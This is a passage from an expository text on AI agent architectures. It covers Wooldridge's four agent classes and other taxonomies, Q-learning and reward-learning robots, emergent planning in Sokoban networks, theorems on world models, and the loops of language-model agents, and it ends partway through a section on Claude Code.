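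The purely reactive robot needs a new table. An easy route goes clockwise around the edge of the room in 8 moves and 4 right turns, so the table has 12 entries instead of 26. The robot can use this table instantly, but someone had to work it out and will have to redo it if the cat moves.

To keep the BDI robot off square (1,1), the programmer adds a condition to its plan for taking a step. If the robot then receives a report of dirt there, it may adopt an intention it can't achieve, and under blind commitment it would never drop that intention. In a layered robot, the designer has to build the ban into two layers. If only the bottom layer treats the square as an obstacle, the planner keeps sending the robot there and the bottom layer keeps turning it away, much as happened with Ferguson's vehicle in front of its large obstacle.

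Wooldridge and Jennings quote three conditions from Ferguson's thesis under which a purely reactive design is good enough. The agent must always be able to sense everything that determines the right action, it must not have to reason about overall constraints on its task while running, and a fixed ranking must be able to replace its goals. Steels's rock collectors meet all three conditions, but a vehicle with a deadline fails the second, and the robot that has to touch its charger fails the third.

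The classes also differ in what an engineer can learn from a failure. When a logic-based agent takes a wrong action, the engineer can trace the proof for that action back to a false fact or a bad rule. A BDI agent's stack of intentions shows what it was trying to do. For a hand-built reactive agent, the engineer may have only the sensor readings and the rules that fired. Wooldridge also notes that if behaviour "emerges" from the interaction of simple rules with the environment, the designer has no principled method for producing it and must rely on trial and error.

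Wooldridge and Jennings had the same worry about hybrids whose parts compete for control, because such designs seemed to them to defy formal description. They admitted that people disagree about whether this matters, but argued that without a theory of why a design works, researchers will struggle to repeat its success elsewhere. Hartley and Pipitone's experience with subsumption supports their argument, since changing the vehicle meant redesigning the controller.

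### The same behaviours at different prices

None of these differences changes which behaviours are possible, because the classes that keep an internal state can all imitate one another if they have enough time and storage. Suppose an agent has a finite number of percepts, makes no random choices and runs for a limited number of steps. Whatever its class, its behaviour is then a function from percept histories to actions, and somebody could write this function out as a finite table with one row per history. Each class can store such a table:

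- A logic-based agent adds every percept to its database and has one rule per row: if the history is this, do that.
- A reactive agent has one module that stores the list of percepts and one behaviour per row that fires when the list matches.
- A BDI agent keeps the list among its beliefs and has one plan per row.
- A layered agent keeps the table in one layer, and its other layers never act.

Choosing a class largely means choosing how to avoid writing a table with a row for every percept sequence, because that table quickly becomes huge. The vacuum robot has only two percepts, but for its first 26 decisions, enough for one lap of a clean room, the table needs $2 + 2^2 + \dots + 2^{26} = 134{,}217{,}726$ rows. A robot that keeps track of its position and heading needs only the 26 entries of its route, a rule for dirt and a few lines of code to update its position.

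The formal model also leaves out time. In a history, the environment produces its next state only after the agent has acted. A designer can add time by dividing it into one-second steps and counting "do nothing" as an action. The agent that takes 40 seconds to prove that it should close a valve then does nothing for 40 steps. A circuit compiled from the same rules is now a different agent, because it closes the valve within one step. The classes are then equivalent only if their computers are fast enough to produce each action within its step.

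### Systems that fit more than one class

Different writers often put the same system in different classes. One example is in *Introduction to Multi-Agent Simulation* (Siebers and Aickelin, 2008), which adopted the four classes for people who simulate organisations. In the table below, GRATE\* is Jennings's design for agents that cooperate on tasks such as managing an electricity network. Firby's reactive action packages (RAPs), also in the table, were the starting point for the three-layer robots.

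| System | Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995 | Müller, 1998 | Wooldridge, 1999 | Siebers and Aickelin, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsumption | Reactive | Reactive | Reactive and layered | Reactive |
| Situated automata | Reactive | Reactive | Reading lists for both logic-based and reactive | Logic-based |
| PRS | Hybrid | Deliberative | BDI | Not listed |
| GRATE\* | Deliberative | Interacting | Not listed | Not listed |
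| RAPs | Reactive | Hybrid | Reactive | Not listed |

A strict reading of Wooldridge's definitions settles two of these cases. He classifies agents by how they make decisions. Situated automata are specified in logic but decide with a circuit, so they are reactive, and the 2009 textbook classifies them that way. His definition of layered agents requires each layer to reason more or less explicitly about the environment. The layers in Brooks's subsumption architecture don't, so it is reactive too.

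Wooldridge's logic-based agent does its proofs while it runs. Siebers and Aickelin write that logic-based agents reason offline, when the program is compiled, but that is true of situated automata. A reader who trusted their description would wrongly expect a logic-based agent to be fast.

Other overlaps remain even under a strict reading of the definitions. GRATE\* has two layers, and its agents act on beliefs, desires and intentions. The later version of InteRRaP has goals and intentions in every layer. A BDI agent can use a theorem prover to generate its options. A cleaning robot could even belong to all four classes, if its bottom layer were a set of reactive rules and its top layer were a BDI program that proves which squares it can reach. The labels describe different aspects of a program: its method of inference, its link from sensing to action, what its data represent and how its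 parts are arranged.

### Other ways to sort agents

Russell and Norvig's textbook sorts agents by the information they use to decide. A simple reflex agent uses only its current percept. A model-based agent also keeps track of parts of the world it can't currently see. These two match Wooldridge's purely reactive and state-based agents. A goal-based agent also considers where its actions lead. For example, a taxi at a junction needs to know the passenger's destination to choose left or right. A utility-based agent compares outcomes by how good they are, which matters when one route to the destination is faster and another is safer. Later editions add learning agents, which can improve any of the other types.

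Russell and Norvig's agent types do not match Wooldridge's classes one to one. A goal-based agent could find its route by proof, by search or from a plan library, so it could belong to any of several of Wooldridge's classes. Russell and Norvig's types are more helpful for working out what an agent needs to know, and Wooldridge's for working out how to program it.

Nwana (1996), in *Software agents*, focused more on what agents do for people. He started from three qualities: autonomy, learning and cooperation. Collaborative agents emphasise autonomy and cooperation, while interface agents, such as personal assistants, emphasise autonomy and learning. Collaborative learning agents combine cooperation with learning. "Truly smart" agents would do all three well, but in his view none existed. He treated the choice between deliberative and reactive designs as a separate question, along with whether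 the agent can move around a network. Combining these distinctions gives types such as "mobile reactive collaborative agents".

Müller's 1998 survey has four kinds of design: reactive, deliberative (including BDI), interacting and hybrid. The interacting kind covers agents built mainly to cooperate or negotiate, a skill that Wooldridge's chapter leaves aside. The second half of the survey is for engineers who have to choose. It sorts applications by whether the agent is hardware or software, and by whether it mainly works alone, with other agents or for a person. Its advice includes the following:

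- Check first whether the job needs an agent. A company whose procedures are stable and well understood can run them with ordinary object-oriented software. Agents may be worthwhile if the services and the terms for using them keep changing.
- For a robot, choose a hybrid. A purely reactive design may work if the job breaks down into very simple agents, but getting useful group behaviour out of them is hard.
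- For a software assistant, worry about the design of the agent last. Learning what the user wants matters much more.
- Don't use a robot's architecture for an internet search program, because it will be far too heavy.
- If the agent has to adapt over the long term, there is little to choose from. Soar was the notable exception.

Müller based this advice on what people had already built with each design, since no theory could supply it. He warned that a design may suit a job even if nobody has tried it there. He may also have preferred hybrids partly because he had designed one, InteRRaP. He cited PRS, RAPs and Soar as mature hybrids, although his table lists PRS and Soar as deliberative.

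### Probability, utility and learning

Wooldridge's function *env* gives the set of states that could follow an action, but not how likely each one is, and the best choice can depend on those probabilities. Suppose a taxi can take a main road, which takes 10 minutes but sometimes has a 60-minute delay, or a side road that always takes 15. If the chance of a delay is 10%, the main road takes $10 + 0.1 \times 60 = 16$ minutes on average and the side road is better. If it is 5%, the average is 13 minutes and the main road is better. The set of possible outcomes is the same in both cases, so an agent that knows only the set can't tell which road is faster on average.

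Utility appears in the 1999 chapter inside the BDI class. Wooldridge says the filter should drop an intention when the expected cost of achieving it exceeds the expected gain, but he doesn't explain how the agent would calculate either. Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent later estimated such quantities, but only to decide when to deliberate.

Learning fits the formal model easily, because a learning agent is a state-based agent whose internal state includes what it has learned. But the four classes describe how an agent uses its rules, plans or axioms, not how it could get better ones. Wooldridge thought learning was vital in some applications and undesirable in others. He counted it among the unsolved problems of purely reactive agents, which by definition store nothing from one moment to the next, so they can improve only if some process changes their rules. One popular approach in the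 1990s was to evolve agents, mostly in the separate field of artificial life.

### The classes in recent surveys

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 use the three kinds of agent from 1995 more often than the four classes from 1999. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes deliberative, reactive and hybrid designs, and treats architecture as one small part of how an agent interacts with its environment. It collects measurements for navigation and tool use but none for architecture. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025) adds learning agents as a fourth kind.

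Other papers add BDI instead. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) describes reactive, deliberative, hybrid and BDI agents, and *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) uses the same four terms to describe newer systems. This list resembles Wooldridge's, except that a broad deliberative class replaces the logic-based one, probably because few people now build agents that choose each action by proof. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) keeps BDI as a way of structuring agents that use language models. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) arranges machine-learning methods within the BDI architecture rather than making learning agents a separate class.

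Many newer surveys drop these classes and sort agents by what they can do, such as using tools, remembering and planning. This approach misses differences in how agents are designed. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examines the source code of programming agents that all use tools, have memory and plan, but whose designs differ in ways that affect cost, reliability and how they fail. Sorting by ability would also miss the difference between older systems such as STRIPS and PRS, which both store facts and follow plans but get their plans in different ways.

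## Reinforcement learning and why it usually produces reactive agents

By 1991 two researchers at IBM had a robot that learned reactive rules by trial and error, though in 1999 Wooldridge found it difficult to see how anyone could design purely reactive agents that learn from experience. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a number, called a reward, after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. The rule that picks the robot's actions needs no memory, but a separate program with a memory rewrites the rule as the rewards come in.

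### Rewards and policies

Most work on reinforcement learning models the agent's task as a Markov decision process. Like Wooldridge's model, this has a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$. It adds:

- $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- $r(s, a)$, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- $\gamma$, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

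A reward that arrives after $t$ more steps counts for $\gamma^t$ of its size. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now. The agent's aim is to maximise its expected return, the average value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future, so the probabilities of what happens next depend only on that state and the action.

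A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action. If it gives a single action for each state, it is a function from $S$ to $A$, which is Wooldridge's definition of a purely reactive agent. *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) also calls a policy that maps states directly to actions "reactive". The table that guided the cleaning robot around its nine squares was a policy worked out by hand.

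### Why the best policy can ignore the past

An agent that sees the present state of a Markov decision process can't do better by also remembering its history. As long as there are finitely many states and actions and $\gamma$ is less than 1, some fixed rule from states to actions does as well as any policy, including those that use the whole history.

Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return that any policy can reach from state $s$, with or without memory.

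1. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ and lands in $s'$. By the Markov property, nothing that happened earlier affects what it can collect from there, so it can expect at most $V^*(s')$. Therefore
$$V^*(s) \le \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$
2. In each state, pick an action that gives this maximum. The result is a fixed rule $\pi : S \to A$, which uses no history.
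3. Follow $\pi$ and apply the inequality again in each state the agent reaches. After $k$ steps, $V^*(s)$ is at most the expected discounted reward from those $k$ steps plus $\gamma^k$ times the average value of $V^*$ in the state the agent has reached.
4. $V^*$ is bounded, because even the largest reward $R$ at every step adds up to only $R/(1-\gamma)$. So the last term shrinks to nothing as $k$ grows, and $V^*(s)$ is at most the return of $\pi$. No policy can beat $V^*$, so $\pi$ is optimal from every state.

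The proof assumes that the process goes on indefinitely. If the robot's battery will last only three more minutes, the best action may depend on the time left, and the designer has to include that time in the state. The proof also doesn't limit the size of the rule or give a method for finding it.

### Q-learning in a corridor

Christopher Watkins's Q-learning, from 1989, finds such a rule without being given the probabilities or the rewards in advance. The agent keeps a table of numbers $Q(s,a)$. Each is an estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it changes one entry:

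$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \Big[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \Big]$$

The bracket is the difference between what the agent has just seen and what it expected. The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence.

Suppose a corridor has three squares, A, B and C, from left to right. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching C, which ends the trip, and 0 otherwise. The step size is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, every table entry starts at 0, and the agent always moves right.

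On the first trip, the move from A to B brings no reward, and every entry for B is still 0, so the entry for A stays at 0. The move from B to C brings a reward of 1, so the entry for B moves halfway from 0 to 1, reaching 0.5. On the second trip, the entry for A moves halfway towards $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, which makes it 0.225, and the entry for B rises to 0.75.

| After trip | "Right" in A | "Right" in B |
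|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| 5 | 0.731 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| Limit | 0.9 | 1 |

Each trip extends the reward's effect back by one square, so in a corridor of 100 squares, the entry for the first square would stay at 0 until the 99th trip.

An agent that always moves right learns nothing about moving left, so a real learner has to try other actions sometimes. If this agent did, its entries for "left" would approach 0.81 in both squares, and its entries for "right" would still be higher.

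While the agent is learning, it is not purely reactive, because the table changes and the agent may act differently on its next visit to the same square. When learning stops, the table is fixed and the agent takes the action with the highest number for its present state. Its choice then depends only on that state, which makes it purely reactive in Wooldridge's sense. The agent never records where its actions lead, which is why researchers call the method model-free. Most applications have too many states for a table, so a neural network estimates the numbers instead, but if the network receives only the present state, the agent's choice still depends only on that state.

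### Robots that learned by reward

Some of the first robots to learn from rewards came out of the same laboratory as the subsumption architecture. Maes and Brooks (1990), in *Learning to Coordinate Behaviors*, gave a six-legged robot ready-made behaviours for moving its legs and had it learn when to use each one. Each behaviour learned the conditions in which it was most likely to bring positive feedback and least likely to bring negative feedback. The robot learned to coordinate its legs and walk forward.

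Taylor (1993) tried the method with four legs in a master's thesis, *Learning to Coordinate Behaviours on a Four-Legged Robot*, and found that it did not transfer well. Some variations did much better in simulation, with the robot falling only occasionally, but adding noise to the leg movements sometimes ruined the result. A six-legged robot can lift three legs and still stand on the other three, while a four-legged robot has much less margin for a bad choice.

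Mahadevan and Connell, the IBM researchers, used Q-learning itself. Their robot, OBELIX, was a cylinder 12 inches across that pushed cardboard boxes around a cluttered laboratory. It could go forward or turn left or right by 22 or 45 degrees. They divided the job into three behaviours, listed here with the highest priority first:

| Behaviour | Active | Reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get unstuck | When the robot has stalled, and for 5 steps afterwards | +1 for moving forward again | −3 for still being stalled |
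| Push | While pushing a box, and for 5 steps after losing it | +1 for moving forward in contact with it | −3 for losing contact |
| Find a box | Otherwise | +3 for moving forward with something close in front | −1 for moving forward with nothing there |

The researchers wrote the conditions, the order of priority and the rewards by hand. The robot learned only which action to take in each situation, and it took a random action 10% of the time so that it would keep trying alternatives.

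The robot's sensors delivered 18 yes-or-no signals, which gives 262,144 possible states and, with five actions, a table of about 1.3 million entries. A learning run lasted 2,000 steps, so the robot could visit only a tiny part of the table, and the program had to apply each experience to many states. One version of the program reduced the 18 signals to 9 and updated all states that were similar enough to the current one. It weighted the signals by importance and never treated two states as similar if the robot was stuck in only one of them. The other version grouped states into clusters as it learned.

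Both versions learned to find boxes much better than a robot acting at random, though not as well as a hand-written program. Over all three behaviours, the learned rules came close to the hand-written ones or beat them. Random actions did badly except at getting unstuck, where they worked quite well.

Mahadevan and Connell also had the robot learn the whole job as a single behaviour. Using clustering, it spent only 35 of 2,000 steps pushing a box, compared with 72 when the job was divided into three behaviours. With the other learning method, the figures were 27 and 65. The researchers attribute the low numbers partly to the difficulty of detecting boxes by sonar. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layers, because the single behaviour was rewarded only for pushing, while the three behaviours received feedback much more often. Mahadevan and Connell count frequent rewards as one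 of the benefits of dividing the job up. A later journal version, *Automatic programming of behavior based robots using reinforcement learning*, added tests in a simulator.

Mahadevan and Connell called each behaviour reactive because it used only the current sensor readings. The robot as a whole was not purely reactive, because it had to remember for five steps that it had recently been touching a box. Without this memory, the pushing behaviour would have switched off the moment the box slipped, before it could learn to correct the mistake. A companion paper, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Robotics by Exploiting the Subsumption Architecture*, presents this as an advantage of the design, because the condition that activates a behaviour is a convenient place to store a little history.

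### Squares that look alike

The proof that the past doesn't matter applies to states, but a robot receives percepts. If two states give the same percept, a rule based on percepts must treat them the same way, even when they call for different actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a very small example, in which an agent must take action $a$ in one state and action $b$ in another to reach its goal, but the two states look identical. Any fixed rule without memory picks the same action in both states, so the agent never reaches the goal. An agent that picks at random reaches it with probability 1.

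Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning has a slightly longer version in which one can work out the cost. A corridor has four squares, with the goal at the right-hand end, and the agent starts at the left. In the second square the controls are reversed, so that "right" moves the agent left and "left" moves it right. All the squares look the same. If the agent chooses "right" with probability $p$ every time, the average number of moves to the goal is

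$$\frac{4 - 2p}{p(1-p)}$$

| Rule | Average moves to the goal |
|---|---|
| Always right, or always left | Never arrives |
| Right 95% of the time | 44 |
| Right 50% of the time | 12 |
| Right 59% of the time, the best mixture | 11.7 |
| Count the moves: right, left, right | 3 |

Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan showed in 1994 that the best fixed rule without memory can be arbitrarily worse than the best random one, which can itself be arbitrarily worse than a policy with memory.

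Some goals cause the same problem even when the agent can see everything. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of the three-square corridor and has to visit the left end and then the right end. It should go left the first time it is in the middle square and right the second time, but a fixed rule based only on its location cannot do both. The proof does not apply here because the reward for reaching the right end depends on where the agent has already been.

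### Memory, search and learned models

An agent can remedy this by storing the missing information. In Sutton and Barto's corridor, an agent that counts its moves always knows where it is, so the count can serve as the state and the proof applies again. This is Wooldridge's state-based agent. DeepMind's program for playing Atari games, published in 2015, used a simple form of this. Its input was the last four images from the screen, because a single image doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Recurrent neural networks, which feed some of their own output back in at the next step, can learn what to remember.

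Memory doesn't help if the agent can see the full state but there are too many states. An optimal reactive rule always exists in a Markov decision process, but it may be as large as the universal plans Ginsberg objected to. The learner may also never visit, during training, the states where it will need the rule. Labiosa and Hanna note that a learned reactive policy may do badly in situations unlike its training, while a planner can handle more situations but takes time.

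AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, plans at the moment of decision. For each move, it does the following:

1. A neural network looks at the position, suggests promising moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search tries out continuations, favouring moves that the network likes, that have led to good positions, or that it has seldom tried.
3. The program plays the move it has explored most.

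During training, the network learns to predict the search's choices and the result of the game. It gradually learns to suggest immediately the moves that the search took time to find, so the next search starts from better suggestions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that AlphaZero still relies on a perfect simulator of the rules. Its successor MuZero learns its own model and searches with it. The model predicts only what the search needs, such as rewards and the value of a position, and not what the board or screen will look like.

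Agents that search a learned model must decide how often to replan, the same question that arose in the Tileworld. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) compares planning once with replanning along the way. On Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, one large search over 9,000 action sequences succeeded in 67.4% of attempts, while replanning with 1,920 sequences in total succeeded in 36.1%. In a simulated maze, replanning with the smaller number succeeded in 89.6% of attempts, against 77.1% for the single large search. Part of the planning can itself become a learned reaction. Most of these planners improve a plan by a fixed procedure, such as trying many random variations and keeping the best. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a network to make the improvements. It equalled or beat existing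 planners on several robot tasks, with 1,000 times fewer simulated runs than the strongest of them.

Labiosa and Hanna trained an agent to choose between reacting and planning, much as Schut and Wooldridge's agent chose whether to deliberate. Its reactive part is a group of neural networks, and the agent treats disagreement among them as a sign that the situation is unfamiliar. Planning takes time in proportion to the length of the plan. If each move takes one unit of time to carry out and half a unit to plan, a four-move plan takes six units in total, so reacting is better if it reaches the same place in fewer than six moves. In five simulated environments, the agent reached its goals faster than agents that always reacted or always planned. When the reactive part improved during training, the agent shifted towards always reacting.

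An agent can also use a model only to learn, not to choose its actions. In Sutton's Dyna, from around 1990, the agent records what each action led to and replays these records between real steps, updating its table as if it had moved. After one trip down the corridor, a Dyna agent could replay the two moves nine times and reach the values that the table gives for trip 10, without moving again. Dreamer, a more recent family of programs, trains its policy almost entirely on sequences generated by a learned model. Both then act without searching, but Dreamer keeps a running summary of what it has seen, so it is a state-based agent and not a purely reactive one.

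An agent can also look beyond the next step by learning whole routines. Sutton and colleagues (1999) called such a routine an option, meaning a small policy with a condition for starting it and a condition for stopping. An agent in the middle of "go to the charger" behaves differently from one in the middle of "fetch the box", even in the same square, because the option it has started persists as an intention does. Labiosa and Hanna treat each plan as an option that runs to its end without reconsideration, so their agent is as bold as any in the Tileworld while it is carrying out a plan.

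### Planning inside a trained network

Somebody chose to add memory, a model or search to each of these agents. An agent that learns without a model and develops something like planning by itself is harder to classify.

The best-studied case is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design, DRC, in 2019. The network has three recurrent layers that run three times before each move, and its internal values are arranged in a grid like the board. Training was model-free, yet the network solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move.

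Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside such a network. They counted an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They used probes, simple classifiers that try to read a given fact from a network's internal values. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the 32 values that a layer held for that square. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had apparently worked out its future moves.

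Across the whole board, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and some changed when they turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues forced the agent to stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate as it waited.

A probe may pick up something that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the network's internal values to see whether this affected the agent's behavior. They built levels with a short and a long route, then gave the short route the pattern for "the agent will never step here" and the start of the long route the pattern for stepping that way. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with the same test using patterns from untrained probes.

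| Layer changed | Agent's own route | Agent's route, untrained patterns | Route of a box | Box's route, untrained patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the patterns guide behaviour, because the agent still finished the level but took a worse route. The evidence is weaker for boxes than for the agent itself.

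Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another DRC network without using probes. They found that 59 of its 96 channels (grids of internal values) marked future routes directly. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. They objected that probes also pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan. Their own interventions on the agent's route worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for a probe.

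Taufeeque and colleagues could also explain much of how the network plans. Some of its weights extend a route by one square in the direction of travel, which makes them part of a model of how moves change positions. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a route until it disappears and another replaces it. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Shorter routes tend to win only because they reach the target sooner. The researchers used these findings to make a network trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares solve one of 40 by 40, by strengthening the weights that extend routes. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks, though they couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

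Sokoban satisfies the conditions of the proof, so a purely reactive optimal policy exists. But training produced an agent that works out a route and stores it, probably because no network of that size could hold the right move for every position. Some channels store the route of a second box until the first is out of the way, somewhat like an intention waiting to be carried out. It is unclear how general this result is. The grid inside a DRC network suits a game played on a grid, although Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man.

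### The theorem about world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked whether a sufficiently capable agent could do without a model at all. They present their answer as bearing on Brooks's claim that a robot can use the world as its own model. By a world model they mean estimates of the probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$. They assume that:

- the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
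- the agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random;
- for every goal of up to $n$ subgoals in order, including "either this or that" goals, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

The agent's choices then determine each probability to within

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the probability is 0.5 and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible, this is about 0.11 for goals with 50 subgoals and 0.05 for goals with 200.

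The proof estimates probabilities in the environment from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a floor is slippery and "forward" moves a cleaning robot only 70% of the time. Someone who knows nothing about the floor asks the robot to choose between two goals, for different values of $k$. For the first goal, it must turn and then succeed in at most $k$ of ten attempts to move forward from a certain square. For the second, it must suck and then succeed in more than $k$. The robot's first action shows which goal it treats as more likely. The chance of at most six successes is 35%, and of at most seven, 62%, so a perfect agent sucks first for every $k$ up to 6 and turns first from 7 onwards. From this switch, the person offering the goals can conclude that "forward" works about 70% of the time.

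The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal. The theorem also doesn't apply to Steels's rock collectors or Brooks's can-collecting robot, since each had a single job. It challenges Brooks's position only where he expected more layers of the same kind to lead to human-level intelligence, which would involve pursuing many goals.

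Real agents are not reliably competent at every goal, so Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. A simplified version of their method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, and this error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

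The significance of the result depends on what "contain" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for very different things, and that any policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its model for planning or anything else. A gigantic table with a row for every goal and history would meet their conditions and "contain" a world model, although it would never predict anything when it acted. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt. That theorem, on agents that adapt to changes in their environment, leaves open whether the agent represents the model internally. The theorem by Richens and colleagues therefore gives a designer no reason to expect the kind of machinery found in the Sokoban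 networks, but it does mean that training a very general agent requires learning how its environment behaves.

In February 2026, Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that act at random, provided $\delta$ is less than one half, and to environments that are partly hidden. Cifuentes points out that the goals in the hidden case refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Because the agent has unlimited time, it can do as well as possible by moving at random after its first action. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might make the result false, and the discounting in ordinary reinforcement learning is such a penalty.

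A more basic objection is that no real agent meets the third assumption. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for any $\delta$ below 1, every imperfect agent with a fixed rule and no memory falls short of the required standard on some sufficiently long goal. Small losses compound, so an agent that is 1% worse than the best at each of 100 subgoals completes the whole sequence only 37% as often.

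Their alternative is to test the agent on one transition at a time, with goals whose success depends only on that transition. With 50 subgoals, $\delta$ at 0.1 and a transition probability of 0.5, this lowers the bound on the error from 0.11 to about 0.04. An agent can pass for the transitions it relies on, such as logging in to a website, and fail for others that it never needs. The basic version of their test takes the true probability as an input, so it is better suited to checking an agent in a known environment than to finding out what an agent has learned about an unknown one.

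## Language-model agents and the four classes

Many of the agents that now log in to websites, answer customers and fix software are language-model agents. A large language model chooses each action, and an ordinary program carries it out and returns the result to the model. Parts of these agents resemble each of Wooldridge's four classes, but none of the resemblances is exact.

### The loop

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test of a function that handles dates. The agent works as follows:

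1. The program sends the model its context, which holds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The model writes some reasoning and then a request to use a tool, in this case to run the tests.
3. The program runs the tests and adds the model's text and the test output to the context.
4. The model reads the longer context and asks for another tool, for example to open a file or change a line. Steps 3 and 4 repeat.
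5. When the model replies without asking for a tool, the program shows the reply to the user and stops.

Researchers call this alternation of reasoning and action ReAct, after a method published in 2022. The general version in *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* also checks each proposed action against a policy and limits the number of rounds. An agent that reaches the limit takes a safe fallback action, such as passing the problem to a person.

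The model's weights don't change while the agent works, so everything the model knows about the task so far is in the context. Let $c_t$ be the context at step $t$ and $M$ the model. The model writes reasoning $r_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$, and the result is $o_{t+1}$:

$$(r_t, a_t) = M(c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = c_t \text{ followed by } r_t,\ a_t,\ o_{t+1}$$

The starting context, which holds the request $o_0$, determines the first reasoning and action. These and $o_1$ determine the next context, and so on. The action at step $t$ therefore depends only on $o_0, \dots, o_t$, which makes the program a standard agent, a function $P^* \to A$. The program stores its history in a list, as in the proof that state-based agents can imitate standard ones. The function in that proof could be a table too large to build, whereas a language model can respond sensibly to histories that nobody has listed.

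In practice, most programs let the model choose its words partly at random. The agent then has a probability for each action, and the context has to record which actions it took, because the observations alone no longer determine them.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) also defines an agent as a function from its history to its next action, and reserves the word for systems that act on an environment. By that standard, a model that reasons at length and then prints an answer is, like MYCIN, not an agent.

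### When the context fills up

Every model has a maximum context length. If the limit is 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and each round adds 2,500, the context is full after 80 rounds. By then the model has processed about $2{,}500 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 80) = 8.1$ million tokens, because it processes the whole context in every round.

The program can drop the oldest entries in the agent's history or have the model summarise them. Either way, the agent no longer has its whole history and becomes an ordinary state-based agent. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes language-model agents in this form. Its agent has a function that does the job of Wooldridge's *next*, combining the agent's old memory with the latest observation, reasoning and feedback.

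If two histories lead to the same summary, the agent will behave the same way after both. For example, if the user said at the start that the function names must not change and the summary omits this, the agent will act as if the user had never said it. If the summary omits a failed repair, the agent may try it again. Some coding agents therefore reload a file of standing instructions, which preserves whatever the user wrote there.

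In ABBEL, a design that *NeSyFS* (2026) compares with ReAct, the model updates a short description of its beliefs about the world at every step, then chooses its action from that description alone. If the description and the latest observation come to 5,000 tokens, the model reads 400,000 tokens over 80 rounds instead of 8.1 million. A person can also read the description to see what the agent believes. But the model has to predict which details will matter later and can't recover those it leaves out.

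### Written reasoning and proof

Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic released in February 2025, is a useful case because its documentation from that year describes permission rules, plans and subordinate agents. It also reasons in writing. For example, it might write that a test fails because the program counts months from zero and should add one, and then edit the line. This looks like a logic-based agent proving $\text{Do}(a)$ and then doing $a$.

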